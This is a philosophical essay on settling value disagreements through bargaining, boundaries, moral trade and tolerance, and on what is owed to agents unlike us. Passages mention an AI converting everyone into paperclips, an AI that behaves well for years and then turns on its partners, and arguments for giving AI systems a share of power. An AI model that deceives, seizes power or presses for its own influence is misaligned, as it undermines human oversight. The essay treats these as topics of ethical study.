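Asking people what they want doesn't help much when their answers are clear but incompatible. For example, Ada and her brother Ben have inherited a house. She wants the spare room for a workshop, he wants it for his piano, and nobody has manipulated either of them. They can probably settle this by talking, but groups that distrust each other may fight instead.

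Suppose a farming village and a religious community both claim a forest of 100 units. The farmers want to clear it and plant crops. The worshippers think it is sacred and want to leave it wild. If they fight, the fighting destroys 20 units and the winner takes the rest. Each side has an even chance of winning and values every unit equally.

### Splitting the forest

A fight leaves 80 units, so with even odds each side can expect 40. Any split that gives each side more than 40 is therefore better for both than fighting. But the farmers and the worshippers would each like 59 units, so they still have to choose among these splits.

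In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) proposed choosing the agreement that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. If the farmers get *x* units, they gain *x* − 40 and the worshippers gain 60 − *x*. An even split gives gains of 10 and 10, with a product of 100. A split of 55 to 45 gives gains of 15 and 5, with a product of 75. Under Nash's rule, each side therefore gets 50.

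Multiplying gains may seem arbitrary, but Nash derived the rule from three conditions. The two sides never settle for an agreement if another would be better for both. If their situations are symmetrical, they gain equally. And if they would choose a certain agreement from a large set of options, they would still choose it after losing some of the options they had passed over. He also assumed that, as with the housemates' scales, multiplying all of one side's utilities by two changes nothing. The proof goes roughly like this:

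1. Choose the scales so that no agreement is worth 0 to each side, and the agreement with the highest product is worth 1 to each.
2. No available agreement then has gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some gamble between it and the first agreement would have a product above 1.
3. Now imagine a larger, symmetrical set of options in which gains can still add up to no more than 2. By the first two conditions, the sides would choose 1 each.
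4. Take the extra options away again. The sides hadn't chosen any of them, so by the third condition they still choose 1 each.

The table compares Nash's rule with maximising the total, counted in how much each unit matters to whoever gets it.

| | Farmers expect from fighting | Worshippers expect from fighting | Nash's split (farmers–worshippers) | Split with the highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
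| Even odds | 40 | 40 | 50–50 | Any |
| Farmers have a 75% chance of winning | 60 | 20 | 70–30 | Any |
| Even odds, but each unit matters twice as much to the worshippers | 40 | 40 | 50–50 | 0–100 |

In the last row, an even split produces a total of 150 and giving the worshippers everything produces 200, so a utilitarian would leave the farmers with nothing. Nash's rule still splits the forest evenly, because doubling the worshippers' numbers doubles every product, so the even split still has the highest. Nobody has to compare how much the forest matters to each side, but if it really does matter more to the worshippers, they get no more of it under this rule.

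The rule's result does depend on power. In the second row the farmers get 70 units because they would probably win a fight, though they need the land no more than before. Rawls denied that "to each according to his threat advantage" is a conception of justice at all. The rule also favours whoever is less afraid of losing. Suppose the odds are even and the worshippers' utility is the square root of the land they get, so that they would accept a certain 20 units in place of an even chance of winning 80. The rule then gives them only about 38.5 units.

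Esteban and Sakovics note that standard bargaining theory takes the disagreement point as given, although it is supposed to be the outcome of some wasteful interaction. The theory therefore leaves out how the two sides became as strong as they are. If better weapons raise the farmers' chances of winning from 50% to 75%, the farmers gain 20 units in bargaining without having to fight, so the weapons are worth buying at any price below 20 units. The worshippers can reason the same way, and if both sides buy weapons, they may return to an even split with less to spend on everything else.

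The 70–30 split could still help avoid a war. Farmers who expect 60 units from fighting have little reason to accept 50, so they may fight if the worshippers insist on an equal split. Nash's rule can identify a compromise that both sides prefer to war, but it doesn't establish that either side is entitled to its share.

### Luke's piano and Matthew's trumpet

Economists have proposed other rules, which don't always give the same result as Nash's. The philosopher Richard Braithwaite discussed the best-known example in a lecture published in 1955. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet in neighbouring rooms, and both are free at the same hour. Each would most like to play alone. Luke can't stand it when they both play, but Matthew prefers that to silence, so Matthew has less to lose if they never agree.

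The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* gives utilities for this case. If Luke and Matthew share out the evenings, Nash's rule lets Luke play on only one evening in 14. The philosopher David Gauthier preferred a rule that gives each person the same fraction of the most he could hope to gain from an agreement. His rule lets Luke play on four evenings in 11. Both rules give Matthew more evenings because both start from the same disagreement point.

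Every known bargaining rule lacks some property that people might want in a fair procedure. Under Nash's rule, someone can end up with less after new options are added, even if all the new options are better for them. Gauthier's rule avoids this, but it can give some of the parties a reason to reopen the bargain among themselves. So even bargainers who accept each other's threats can reasonably disagree about which rule to use.

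### Somewhere to walk away to

The disagreement point may also change during the talks. In a business negotiation, you might go home if the other person's price is too high, but have him arrested if he threatens you. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, concludes that a fixed disagreement point exists only if something protects it. For many people, that protected fallback is their home. Norms such as minding your own business make bargaining simpler because they let people walk away.

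Critch, who works on AI safety, proposes using boundaries to identify each side's disagreement point, the fallback if they can't agree. A boundary in his sense is a layer that separates a living system from its surroundings, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border. He would first ask whether a physical barrier already protects each side. If none does, he would look for a social convention that does. If there is none either, he would ask whether the two sides would have agreed to respect each other's boundaries before knowing which side they would be on. *Justice as Optimific Bargaining* goes further and treats disagreement points as rights, chosen to equalise the parties' bargaining power.

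Such conventions can arise without anyone designing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes models by the American philosopher Brian Skyrms in which players compete for a resource and can signal their attachment to a place. They avoid fights by claiming the whole resource when they are at home and none of it when they are away.

Critch's proposal gives a reason to ignore some threats, which Nash's theory lacks. Ben isn't allowed to smash Ada's radios to get the spare room, so he can't improve his share by offering not to. But in the forest, the two sides are arguing about the boundary itself. If a court bans fighting and orders everyone to leave the trees alone until they reach an agreement, the worshippers already have everything they asked for and no reason to negotiate. If the court lets the farmers clear land during the talks, the farmers have no reason to hurry. The court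 can't choose a fair fallback without first deciding who is entitled to what.

### Paul gives up meat

Two sides can often do better by bargaining over several things at once. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) discusses the example of Victoria, a vegetarian who cares above all about animal suffering, and her friend Paul, who gives 10% of his income to fight poverty and doesn't think animals matter morally. Victoria agrees to give 1% of her income to fight poverty if Paul stops eating meat. Each makes a small sacrifice and gets something that matters more to them. Ord uses the term "moral trade" for any trade made possible by differences in people's moral views.

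Agents with opposing goals can also benefit from trade. Suppose Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. The donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the money to Oxfam instead. Both can prefer this deal even if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each sees the original donations as worth a net $500 to their own cause. Each should then prefer giving $2,000 to Oxfam as long as a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own side's charity.

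Sometimes no simple exchange works. Suppose two friends each have a project for Sunday afternoon. Working alone is worth 5 to each of them. Working together is worth 12 to the friend whose project they choose and 4 to the other. Neither will agree to join the other's project, but both should agree to toss a coin for it, since that gives each an expected 8. They could also choose one project and compensate the friend whose project they didn't choose, for example with a donation to a charity she supports. Ben and Ada could use either method to decide about the spare room.

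The farmers and worshippers might have more to trade than trees. If the worshippers think hunting deer is murder, and the farmers hardly care about venison, the farmers could give up hunting in return for ten more units of land.

Voters have made similar trades. Before the 2000 American presidential election, websites matched Ralph Nader supporters in swing states with Al Gore supporters in safe states. The Gore supporter would vote for Nader, who needed 5% of the national vote to qualify for federal funding, and the Nader supporter would vote for Gore where it might decide the result. A federal appeals court later held that such swaps were legal.

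These trades require two kinds of trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul has stopped eating meat, which Ord calls factual trust. Receipts can show that someone has made a donation, and both parties can deposit money that they lose if they cheat. Victoria also has to trust that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which Ord calls counterfactual trust. No contract can establish that, and Paul may not know himself. Ord thinks this kind of trust works best between friends and over short periods.

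Moral trade can also encourage bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that Victoria will pay him to stop. Ord doubts that this would do much harm overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed offers made things worse. His argument is less reassuring when the threatened harm is severe. Suppose the farmers never meant to touch the oldest grove, but hire loggers so that the worshippers will pay to send them home. Paying may be better for the worshippers than losing the grove, even though a reputation for never paying would have kept the loggers away. They could refuse to give in to threats made only to get paid, but they would have to know what the farmers intended.

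### Whom people trust

Consequentialists may have particular trouble with trust. If nobody could ever find out that Victoria had broken the deal, and her money would do more good elsewhere, most forms of consequentialism imply that she should break it. Ord points out that a strict refusal to lie or break promises can make someone a better trading partner. In the comments on *Morality as “Coordination”, vs “Do-Gooding”*, one reader similarly objects that people don't trust someone who calculates each time whether to cooperate. Another replies that a sensible consequentialist counts the loss of trust among the consequences. That reply is good when others might find out, but in Victoria's case nobody could.

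In *Inference of Trustworthiness From Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), Jim Everett, David Pizarro and Molly Crockett tested whether people prefer partners who don't calculate consequences. In five studies, participants judged other people by their answers to dilemmas like the footbridge case. They rated those who refused to sacrifice one person to save several as more moral and more trustworthy, and trusted them with more money in games where the other player could keep it.

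Everett and a larger group tested this again during the COVID-19 pandemic, with almost 24,000 people in 22 countries. Participants had less trust in leaders who would sacrifice some people to save more, but more trust in leaders who gave equal weight to everyone's welfare, including that of people abroad. So people seem to object to using someone as a means rather than to impartiality, at least in a leader.

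Dries Bostyn, Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and Arne Roets later varied several features of the dilemmas, such as whether the harm was fatal, and found that participants' own views affected trust much more than these features did. Participants trusted people who would make the same choice about the sacrifice as they would. The original preference may therefore arise partly because most people dislike pushing someone off a bridge and trust those who agree with them.

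None of these experiments measured whether people who refuse to sacrifice one person for five are more likely to keep their word. But the results suggest that someone who openly says she would make that sacrifice may find fewer partners, and a consequentialist has to count that as a disadvantage.

### Rotten compromises

A deal can suit everyone who makes it but be terrible for someone else. Suppose the farmers keep serfs, some of whom have escaped to the worshippers. The farmers offer 60 units of forest if the worshippers return them and anyone who escapes in future. Both communities prefer this to an even split without that condition. Nash's rule doesn't exclude the deal, because the serfs aren't among the bargainers.

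The philosopher Avishai Margalit would forbid the deal. He calls a compromise rotten if it establishes or maintains an inhuman regime, meaning one of cruelty and humiliation, and says that people must avoid such compromises "come what may". He argues that these regimes attack the basis of morality because they don't treat human beings as human. According to Carnegie Council's *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2009), many of his examples are arrangements made with the great tyrannies of the early and mid-20th century.

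Margalit otherwise wants to leave as much room as possible for compromise. The New York Review of Books quotes him as pursuing "just a peace, rather than ... a just peace". He could therefore accept the 70–30 split to avoid a war, even though it reflects only the farmers' strength. The worshippers would lose land, but nobody would have to live under a regime of cruelty.

Margalit's limit on compromise is hard to apply because, as Commonweal points out, he doesn't think all inhuman regimes are equally bad. Hitler's Germany excluded some human beings from moral concern altogether. Margalit thinks Stalin's Soviet Union, though cruel, didn't reject the idea of a shared humanity in the same way, and that compromising with it was more acceptable. This seems reasonable for an alliance against Hitler, but it means that a regime's cruelty doesn't by itself determine whether others may compromise with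 it.

"Come what may" also faces the same difficulty as other absolute limits. If refusing to return ten serfs would start a war that killed thousands, including most of the other serfs, a threshold view might allow the deal. Margalit's rule is easier to defend as a very strong presumption, especially since negotiators easily exaggerate what peace requires when other people will suffer for it.

### Decency, care and consent

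Lukas Gloor, who writes about ethics and effective altruism, distinguishes two parts of morality. *Minimal morality* requires everyone to respect the fact that other people have different goals, which he sums up as "don't be a jerk". *Ambitious morality* is the attempt to do the most altruistic thing, which some people make the aim of their lives. On Gloor's view, a stranger who wants to do as much good as possible confuses the two if they try to end the argument about the forest by helping whichever side would feed more people.

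Gloor thinks ambitious morality has several defensible versions, just as athletic fitness differs between sprinters and marathon runners. Minimal morality has its own authority and isn't just a less demanding version of these ideals. So altruists who disagree about what is best still owe each other minimal morality. A commenter on *Morality as “Coordination”, vs “Do-Gooding”* makes the same point about politics. He rejects Republican values, but it wouldn't occur to him to poison a Republican neighbour's tea on election day.

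This rules out helping the farmers to seize the forest. It doesn't settle how to divide the forest, because both communities can behave decently and still want the same trees. Gloor also admits that it is unclear how much minimal morality requires. Someone who is starving may think that sharing food with her is part of ordinary decency, not an optional ambition.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes three ways of being altruistic towards someone. *Care* means promoting her welfare, as the helper understands it. *Cooperation* means increasing her ability to achieve her own goals. *Deference* means doing as she says. Ngo thinks care mainly suits those who are much less capable than oneself, cooperation suits equals, and deference suits trustworthy people who are much more capable, such as a good leader. Between equals, care alone easily leads to conflict, because each has a different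 idea of what is good for the other and neither can fully trust the other's motives. The worshippers, for example, won't be grateful to farmers who destroy their forest to feed them better.

This is useful advice about which attitude is likely to work, but differences in ability don't settle what people owe each other. If an overwhelming army made the farmers far more capable than the worshippers, the farmers would still have no better claim to decide what was good for the worshippers. Bob's doctor is more capable than Bob in medical matters, but she must still respect his refusal of the feeding tube.

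Abram Demski, an AI researcher, bases helpfulness on consent. He imagines a household robot that acts only when it is confident that its owner wants it to and understands the consequences. It doesn't try to work out what she values and then bring about as much of it as possible. If it knows she likes cream, it can add some to her coffee without asking, since she would expect that. But it won't question her about her private life unless she has agreed to such questions, even if the answers would help it serve her better.

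Demski's robot would avoid some of the faults of a benefactor like Scobie, who acted for his wife without letting her decide. It would still have to work out what she believes and wants in order to know what she has agreed to, and Demski concedes that this may be as hard as learning her values. Consent is also harder to use with more people, because few actions have the consent of everyone they affect. Demski has no settled answer to this. If the robot needed both communities' permission to touch the forest, it would have to leave the forest alone, which is again the outcome the worshippers want.

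### Disagreement that lasts

Perhaps the two communities would agree if they had enough time and information. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) call the general version of this idea the Axiom of Rational Convergence, which holds that rational agents would eventually settle on a single ethics if they kept talking under ideal conditions. The group, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Geometry is consistent with or without that axiom, and the version to use depends on whether one is describing a plane or a sphere.

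They prefer not to rely on convergence, because many disagreements have persisted despite more education, information and time to think. They ask how people can live together anyway, and point to courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise, which work without shared values. The worshippers might consider a court's ruling sacrilege and still obey it because they accept the court's procedure, fear punishment, benefit from the legal system in other ways or have always obeyed courts.

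Leibo and colleagues apply this to AI systems, which they think developers shouldn't try to align with one set of human values. They want these systems to have more information about the setting they are used in. For example, a mildly offensive joke may be acceptable from an assistant that helps write comedy but not from one that gives technical support. They also want the systems to keep adapting as norms change. They think communities should be able to shape the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society, and that users, developers, platforms and regulators should share authority over them.

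They seem right that people can agree on a court without agreeing about the forest. But their position is harder to defend because they treat standards of evidence as local too. They accept that better information can resolve some disputes, such as whether crops would grow in the forest's soil. A survey can settle that question only if both communities accept the same standards for judging it.

Leibo and colleagues also deny that their view is relativist, because we can study rigorously which institutions keep conflict under control. Such study is possible, but an institution can control conflict by frightening people into silence. They do allow for widely shared condemnations of extreme acts such as war crimes, and defend these condemnations as practical principles that protect coexistence. Margalit would forbid the two communities to return the escaped serfs even if returning them kept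 the peace for a century. A defence based on coexistence seems to forbid this only if the serfs count among those who must coexist.

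## Agents whose values or minds are unlike ours

The serfs obviously count, because they are people who can suffer and who want to run their own lives. It is harder to say what we would owe to agents who felt nothing, or who wanted something that seemed worthless or monstrous to us. Philosophers mostly have to invent such agents. Many of the examples come from writers who worry about AI, but most of these examples would work as well with aliens or unusual humans.

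### What Clippy has in common with a utilitarian

Clippy is an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it became powerful enough, it would kill everyone to make paperclips from the atoms in their bodies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, uses this kind of example to show how a very capable machine with the wrong goal could be a disaster.

In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) argues that a utilitarian with enough power would look much like Clippy, the hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips. A utilitarian who wants the most pleasure possible should replace a mildly happy person with a computer if the same matter and energy would then produce a thousand times as much pleasure, and she should go on to replace everyone else. If she wanted beauty instead of pleasure, she would still replace everyone, but with something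 different. Threshold views, on which moral constraints give way when enough is at stake, have a similar problem, because a constraint that gives way for a thousand lives also gives way for a galaxy full of bliss.

No actual utilitarian can do this, and most would keep to ordinary moral rules for reasons like Harsanyi's. But those reasons depend on people's need to rely on each other, so an agent that no longer needed anyone's cooperation would have less reason to follow the rules.

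Yudkowsky once asked the podcaster Lex Fridman to imagine being trapped in a computer owned by very slow-moving aliens, whose society had something like factory farming. Fridman eventually agreed that he wouldn't slaughter them all to escape. Carlsmith thinks Fridman wouldn't do it because the aliens don't want to die, and that this is itself a reason not to kill them. He calls this attitude niceness. A nice agent gives other agents' preferences some intrinsic weight without adopting them. She helps others on their own terms when she gives up little by doing so, and she doesn't enslave them.

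He thinks preference utilitarians go too far by giving weight only to preferences. If there were a billion Clippies, a preference utilitarian might have to spend her life making paperclips. A nice agent could instead give the Clippies a warehouse for their paperclips and spend her own life on something better. This is closer to how most people treat a neighbour with a strange hobby, though it leaves open how much weight the Clippies' preferences deserve.

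### The neighbours' garage

In the essay's example, some of the neighbours are kind, scrupulously law-abiding humans who spend most of their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their gardens and garages. Others on the street have pastimes comparable to Ada's radios. Alicia listens to noise music, Maria collects stamps, and Jim watches bad television while drunk.

A liberal leaves the paperclip lovers alone if they aren't breaking any laws or hurting anyone. Someone who minds what the paperclip lovers keep in their garages has what Carlsmith calls a *meddling preference*, meaning a preference about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs, such as their home or their body. Wanting the neighbours to honour their contracts isn't meddling, because it concerns how people treat each other across the boundaries of those spaces.

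Theories that rank whole worlds by how good they are tend to have meddling implications, because people's private lives are part of the world. If Jim would enjoy Mozart more than television, a utilitarian thinks the world would be better if he changed his habits. That doesn't mean anyone may change them for him, but a utilitarian with enough power and no worries about side effects would have no reason not to.

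People may not do whatever they like in their own homes, such as torture a child. Carlsmith observes that the intrusions we think are justified often prevent someone inside from violating another person's boundaries. If Fridman woke up among peaceful aliens who made paperclips and never suffered, he should mostly leave them alone, even if he could use their factories for something he liked more.

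A commenter on Carlsmith's essay makes the good point that if we look only at boundaries, it is hard to say how abuse differs from what parents ordinarily do, such as telling their children what to eat, sending them to school and having them vaccinated. In practice, we ask which treatment harms the child. So we can't decide what people may do at home without making some judgements about welfare. Carlsmith admits that he has no settled theory of boundaries and doesn't know, for example, whether a government may tax rich paperclip lovers to help poor people who love staples. But we can see without a complete theory that a stack of paperclips in a garage harms nobody.

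### Twenty billion galaxies

Suppose the paperclip lovers are cleverer and better organised than everyone else. They grow rich through honest trade that also benefits their customers, have more children than other people, and win elections fairly. Eventually they have more power than all other groups combined. They still respect everyone's rights, and the rest of humanity lives in comfort with far more space than people have today. But humans might one day reach roughly twenty billion galaxies, and the paperclip lovers turn most of them into paperclips.

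Carlsmith says this would be "a catastrophic waste of potential". He prefers joy, love and beauty to paperclips, and he concedes that a society could respect everyone's legal rights even as all three disappeared. Respecting boundaries is therefore not enough for a good future. Some agents also have to care about good things and have enough power to keep them going.

Even so, he thinks this outcome is very different from one in which Clippy kills everyone. He distinguishes three things people might do when they disagree about values:

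- **Defending boundaries.** If five people break into your house to kill you, you may kill all five if you have to. You may not run over five pedestrians to reach a hospital in time, although you would save the same life.
- **Competing for resources.** Two countries may race to settle an uninhabited island. Each may try to win, but neither may attack the other just for wanting the island.
- **Becoming an aggressor.** Someone who seizes the paperclip lovers' property to make better use of it is doing what people fear from Clippy.

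Nobody owns the galaxies yet, so opposing the paperclip lovers' plan for them is competition. Carlsmith adds that the more differences in values we treat as grounds for force, the more we are asking for either violence or a world where everyone has the same values.

A utilitarian will say that if the waste is really catastrophic, it is odd to allow it for the sake of politeness. This objection has some merit, since even people who believe in constraints often make exceptions for catastrophes. But the other groups have options besides using force and giving up. They could try to persuade the paperclip lovers, agree on shares of the galaxies before one side has all the power, or pass laws that limit how much any one group may own. Carlsmith sets aside why the existing political system would let one group take so much, but the answer greatly affects what the others could do without becoming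 aggressors.

The example also makes the loss look as large as possible, because paperclips are dull. Another reader comments that a future full of strange music we couldn't understand might still contain much that we would admire.

### Who gets a say

In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought more carefully. He wanted the AI to consult everyone's values, not just its programmers', partly out of fairness. Carlsmith argues that if the programmers already shared the world with AI systems that had moral standing, the same considerations would favour giving those systems a say too. It would be prejudice to exclude them because they aren't human, and if having different values were a reason to exclude them, it would be a reason to exclude many humans too.

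The computer scientist Wei Dai replied in the comments that humanity should keep its options open, because we can share power later if careful thought shows that we should, but we may not be able to get it back. Carlsmith answered that the programmers could use the same argument to keep power from the rest of humanity. Wei Dai said the cases differ in two ways. Other people already have some power and would fight to keep it, while the AI systems would be getting more than they had. The second difference, he said, is that small groups have a poor record of solving moral questions by themselves.

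These are good reasons for the programmers to include other people, but weaker reasons for excluding AI systems that already take part in society, since those systems would also lose influence. Still, someone unsure whether a system has moral standing can reasonably hesitate to give it a permanent share of power.

### Aliens who eat their children

Yudkowsky's science fiction novella *Three Worlds Collide* (2009), which he wrote partly to illustrate his views on ethics, describes aliens whose values are much harder to tolerate than a desire for paperclips. In its first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens*, a human spaceship meets a species whose parents each have about a hundred children and eat nearly all of them. The children are conscious, can talk, and beg for their lives. The aliens' ancestors ate their young because they couldn't feed them all. Their descendants, whose word for "good"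 literally means eating children, could prevent the extra births but choose not to because they think this sacrifice is the centre of morality.

The humans then meet a more advanced species, the Super Happy People, who have abolished their own pain, embarrassment and unhappy love. They are as horrified by human suffering as the humans are by the Babyeaters eating their children. They propose a compromise in which all three species change. The Babyeaters would eat their young only before the young became conscious. Humans would give up pain, embarrassment and romantic troubles. In return, the Super Happy People would learn to enjoy art and humour. To please the Babyeaters, both the humans and the Super Happy People would also have extra infants and eat them before the infants became conscious.

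The Babyeaters refuse, so the Super Happy People plan to change them by force. The humans can't win a war against the Super Happy People either. In one ending the humans undergo the change, and in the other the crew cut humanity off from the aliens by blowing up a star system with fifteen billion inhabitants, most of whom can't leave in time.

Niceness doesn't require anyone to leave the Babyeaters alone, because the children are agents too and they object. A treaty that let each species treat its own young as it liked would leave out the children, just as the farmers' offer to the worshippers left out the serfs. The story would be a much weaker argument for intervening if these aliens merely collected paperclips.

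But the Super Happy People can make a similar argument about humans, whose children also feel pain, never agreed to it, and cry for it to stop. This seems a good reason to offer the children better pain relief, but it is a much weaker reason to abolish embarrassment in adults who would rather keep it. The Super Happy People also offer compensation, but that doesn't replace consent, just as a cheque from Ben wouldn't replace Ada's consent to his selling her radios.

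If so, humans should also do no more to adult Babyeaters than they must to protect the children. But rescued children will grow up wanting to eat their own children, so the rescuers would have to guard them for life or change that desire. Changing it seems less bad, but it would still alter what this species cares about most. The best defence of changing it is that this would protect someone else, which is not true of what the Super Happy People want to do to human adults.

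### Artemis

The Babyeaters and the Super Happy People have strong feelings. Mogensen asks what we would owe to an agent who has none, whom he calls Artemis. She might be an alien or a robot. She reflects on what is worth doing and acts on her conclusions. Her judgements are coherent and mostly accurate, she understands her options, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. But she never feels joy, sorrow, pleasure or pain. His argument has roughly these steps:

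1. Nothing can be good or bad for an agent who is incapable of feeling.
2. An agent can be autonomous, or govern herself by her own judgement, without being capable of feeling.
3. So an agent can be autonomous even though nothing is good or bad for her.
4. An agent's autonomy can be a reason not to interfere with her, apart from any effect on her welfare.
5. So we can wrong an agent even if we can't harm or benefit her.

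Mogensen defends the first step with the popular idea that what is good for someone can't leave her completely cold. Suppose Stan, a city lawyer, sincerely believes that he would be better off in a small town near his family, but whenever he visits, he becomes glum and can hardly get out of bed. Mogensen thinks Stan is wrong about what is good for him. If Stan were merely too burnt out to look forward to moving, he might still be disposed to enjoy it. Artemis has no such dispositions, so everything leaves her cold.

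Many theories of welfare, but not all, imply that Artemis has none. Some philosophers think knowledge is good for people whether or not they enjoy it. Mogensen replies that Artemis might have only degrees of confidence, never full beliefs, and so might not know anything in the usual sense. This reply is rather strained, since it would be odd if she could gain welfare just by rounding 99% up to certainty. He also accepts that some philosophers count self-government itself as good for the person who has it. If they are right, Artemis has welfare as well as moral standing, and we might owe her more help than he thinks.

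The second step is more secure. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he doesn't enjoy it or think it does any good. His urge explains what he does but doesn't make sense of it. Ada's love of radios makes sense of what *she* does, and so would a belief that restoring them was worthwhile. Mogensen thinks either a feeling or a belief of this kind is enough, so Artemis can act for reasons.

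People sometimes do things only because they think they should, such as visiting a dull relative, and we don't think others may stop them just because they feel no enthusiasm. The same may apply to an agent without emotions, even if we doubt that she really values anything because valuing usually involves emotion.

### A treat for a hamster

One of Mogensen's two arguments for the fourth step starts from duties we already have. The case of Dev's stew suggests that we should respect people's moral convictions as well as their plans for their own good. If respect doesn't depend on welfare in such cases, he sees no reason why it should disappear when an agent has no welfare at all.

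This isn't quite enough, because Dev can himself be better or worse off, and someone could say that we must respect his choices about animals only because of that.

The other argument avoids this problem. The philosopher David Chalmers imagines *Vulcans*, named after the logical aliens in *Star Trek*. His Vulcans are conscious and have intellectual and moral goals, but no feelings. Mogensen asks whether it would be permissible to kill any number of them to give a hamster a berry. If only feelings matter, it would be, since the hamster would enjoy the berry and the Vulcans would lose no happiness. Chalmers thinks killing them would be monstrous, and Mogensen agrees.

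Autonomy explains well why killing Vulcans seems wrong. It is seriously wrong to kill a person who wants to live, even painlessly, and even if she is so unhappy that living longer would do her no good. Killing a gloomy person also seems about as wrong as killing a cheerful one. Consciousness alone is a weaker explanation. Mogensen imagines a sea creature whose whole mental life is a single low, muffled, unchanging tone. If it matters more than an unconscious creature, it surely doesn't matter much more. The value other people place on Vulcans doesn't explain the wrongness either, since killing them seems wrong even if nobody else values them.

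The main weakness is that Vulcans are hard to imagine accurately. The ones on television have feelings that they control. When we picture a Vulcan who wants to finish a proof, we may also picture her being disappointed if someone stops her. Even when we remember that she wouldn't be, it still seems wrong to kill her for a berry.

### Zombies

A philosophical *zombie* is physically identical to a human being but has no experiences. It talks about its plans and changes its mind when it hears a good argument. If such behaviour were enough for autonomy, a zombie would have the same claim to respect as a Vulcan. Chalmers thinks it is at least reasonable to believe that we could kill zombies for small benefits to conscious beings. If he is right, autonomy isn't sufficient for moral standing.

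The table shows what would follow on Mogensen's view.

| Agent | Conscious | Has feelings | Governs itself | What others owe it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Yes | Yes | No | Concern for its welfare |
| Ada | Yes | Yes | Yes | Concern and respect |
| Vulcan | Yes | No | Yes | Respect |
| Sea creature with one dull tone | Yes | No | No | Little, if anything |
| Zombie | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |

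One response is that autonomy matters only in conscious agents. Mogensen worries that this is a kind of prejudice. It implies that stopping a conscious agent from carrying out its plans can be wrong, while doing the same to a non-conscious agent can not matter at all, although both lose the same control over their lives. Carlsmith has a related worry that aliens might decide we aren't "schmonscious", because our brains lack some feature they consider essential, and conclude that they could do what they liked with us. But consciousness isn't an arbitrary feature like skin colour. Many people think that without it there is nobody to wrong, and calling that view a prejudice doesn't refute it.

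Another response is that an agent can't be autonomous without being conscious. Some scientists think information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its specialised systems at once. An agent may need something like this to bring all her reasons together and act on them. Others think a mental state is conscious when the mind represents it in another mental state, and people may need to represent their desires this way to step back from them. But if either theory is true, we know it only from science, so we can still imagine zombies. Some philosophers want a moral theory to give the right answer even about impossible cases that we can imagine.

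Mogensen finds a third response the most promising. When you see snow covering the garden, your experience helps justify your belief that it has snowed. People with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, can correctly guess what is in front of them without seeing it, and their guesses don't seem justified in the same way. If rational belief requires experience, zombies aren't rational, so they aren't autonomous either. This would explain why Vulcans matter and zombies don't. However, someone with blindsight who learned that his guesses were nearly always right could surely come to rely on them rationally. He could learn this from his other conscious experiences, but it is not obvious that a machine with reliable sensors would need any conscious experience to rely on them rationally.

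The case for respecting Vulcans is fairly strong, but the case for respecting unconscious agents depends on unsettled questions about the mind. Mogensen thinks the Vulcan case could soon matter in practice, because a conscious AI might have no body, and many theories tie emotion to the body.

It also matters whether such an agent has a welfare. If Artemis had none, all her requests would be like the request for help with a monument in Scanlon's example, rather than the request for food. We would have to leave her projects alone, but we might have little duty to help with them.

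### Asking instead of testing

*Cooperationism*, an essay posted online in early 2026, proposes that we respect agents' preferences directly instead of making moral concern depend on consciousness. Its author would still care about his friends if a test showed that they had no experiences, so he concludes that experience was never why he cared. On his view, an agent counts if it would help us in a similar situation and we can find out what it wants, by communicating with it or working out what it would say. For example, we should jump in to save a drowning man because he would tell us afterwards that we did the right thing.

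Approval after the fact isn't always enough, as Ada's gratitude for the jigsaw pill showed. The proposal therefore lets agents choose beforehand how others should judge what is done for them. For example, Ada might trust the opinion she will have next week about a haircut, but not about the pill.

The argument about friends is less convincing. People would probably keep caring about friends who turned out to be zombies, but they might do so from habit or loyalty. An agent's claim to be helped also probably doesn't depend on its willingness to help others. A selfish man who would never rescue anyone still has a claim to be pulled out of a river. Mogensen's account handles this case better, because the man's authority over his life doesn't depend on how he would use it.

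A commenter on *Cooperationism* raises the further problem that a language model might say it wants something without wanting it, much as people sometimes answer "you too" when a waiter says "enjoy your meal". If half the texts it learned from called something good and half called it bad, it might give each answer half the time without preferring either. So before we can rely on what agents say they want, we have to know whether they want anything and whether their words express it. The author worries that training changes what models say about themselves, and it seems sensible to avoid training that makes their reports less reliable.

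### When the other side can't fight back

Many of the benefits of tolerance come from avoiding fights between groups of roughly equal strength. If one agent became vastly stronger than everyone else, it could take what it wanted without a destructive war. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes gives several reasons to think cooperation might not last among advanced AI systems. A human who wants allies has to treat people well, but an AI might copy itself instead. Most people are honest partly because they care about others, while an AI might behave well for years and turn on its partners as soon as it stood to gain. New weapons could also make boundaries much harder to defend.

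This is a serious objection to relying on tolerance for protection, but it doesn't show that the strong owe the weak nothing. Ben could easily overpower a small child, but that gives him no right to the child's toys. If we respect others only because they could hurt us, we should expect them to treat us the same way when they are stronger. Carlsmith's niceness is supposed to persist when the balance of power changes, because a nice agent gives weight to what others want for its own sake.

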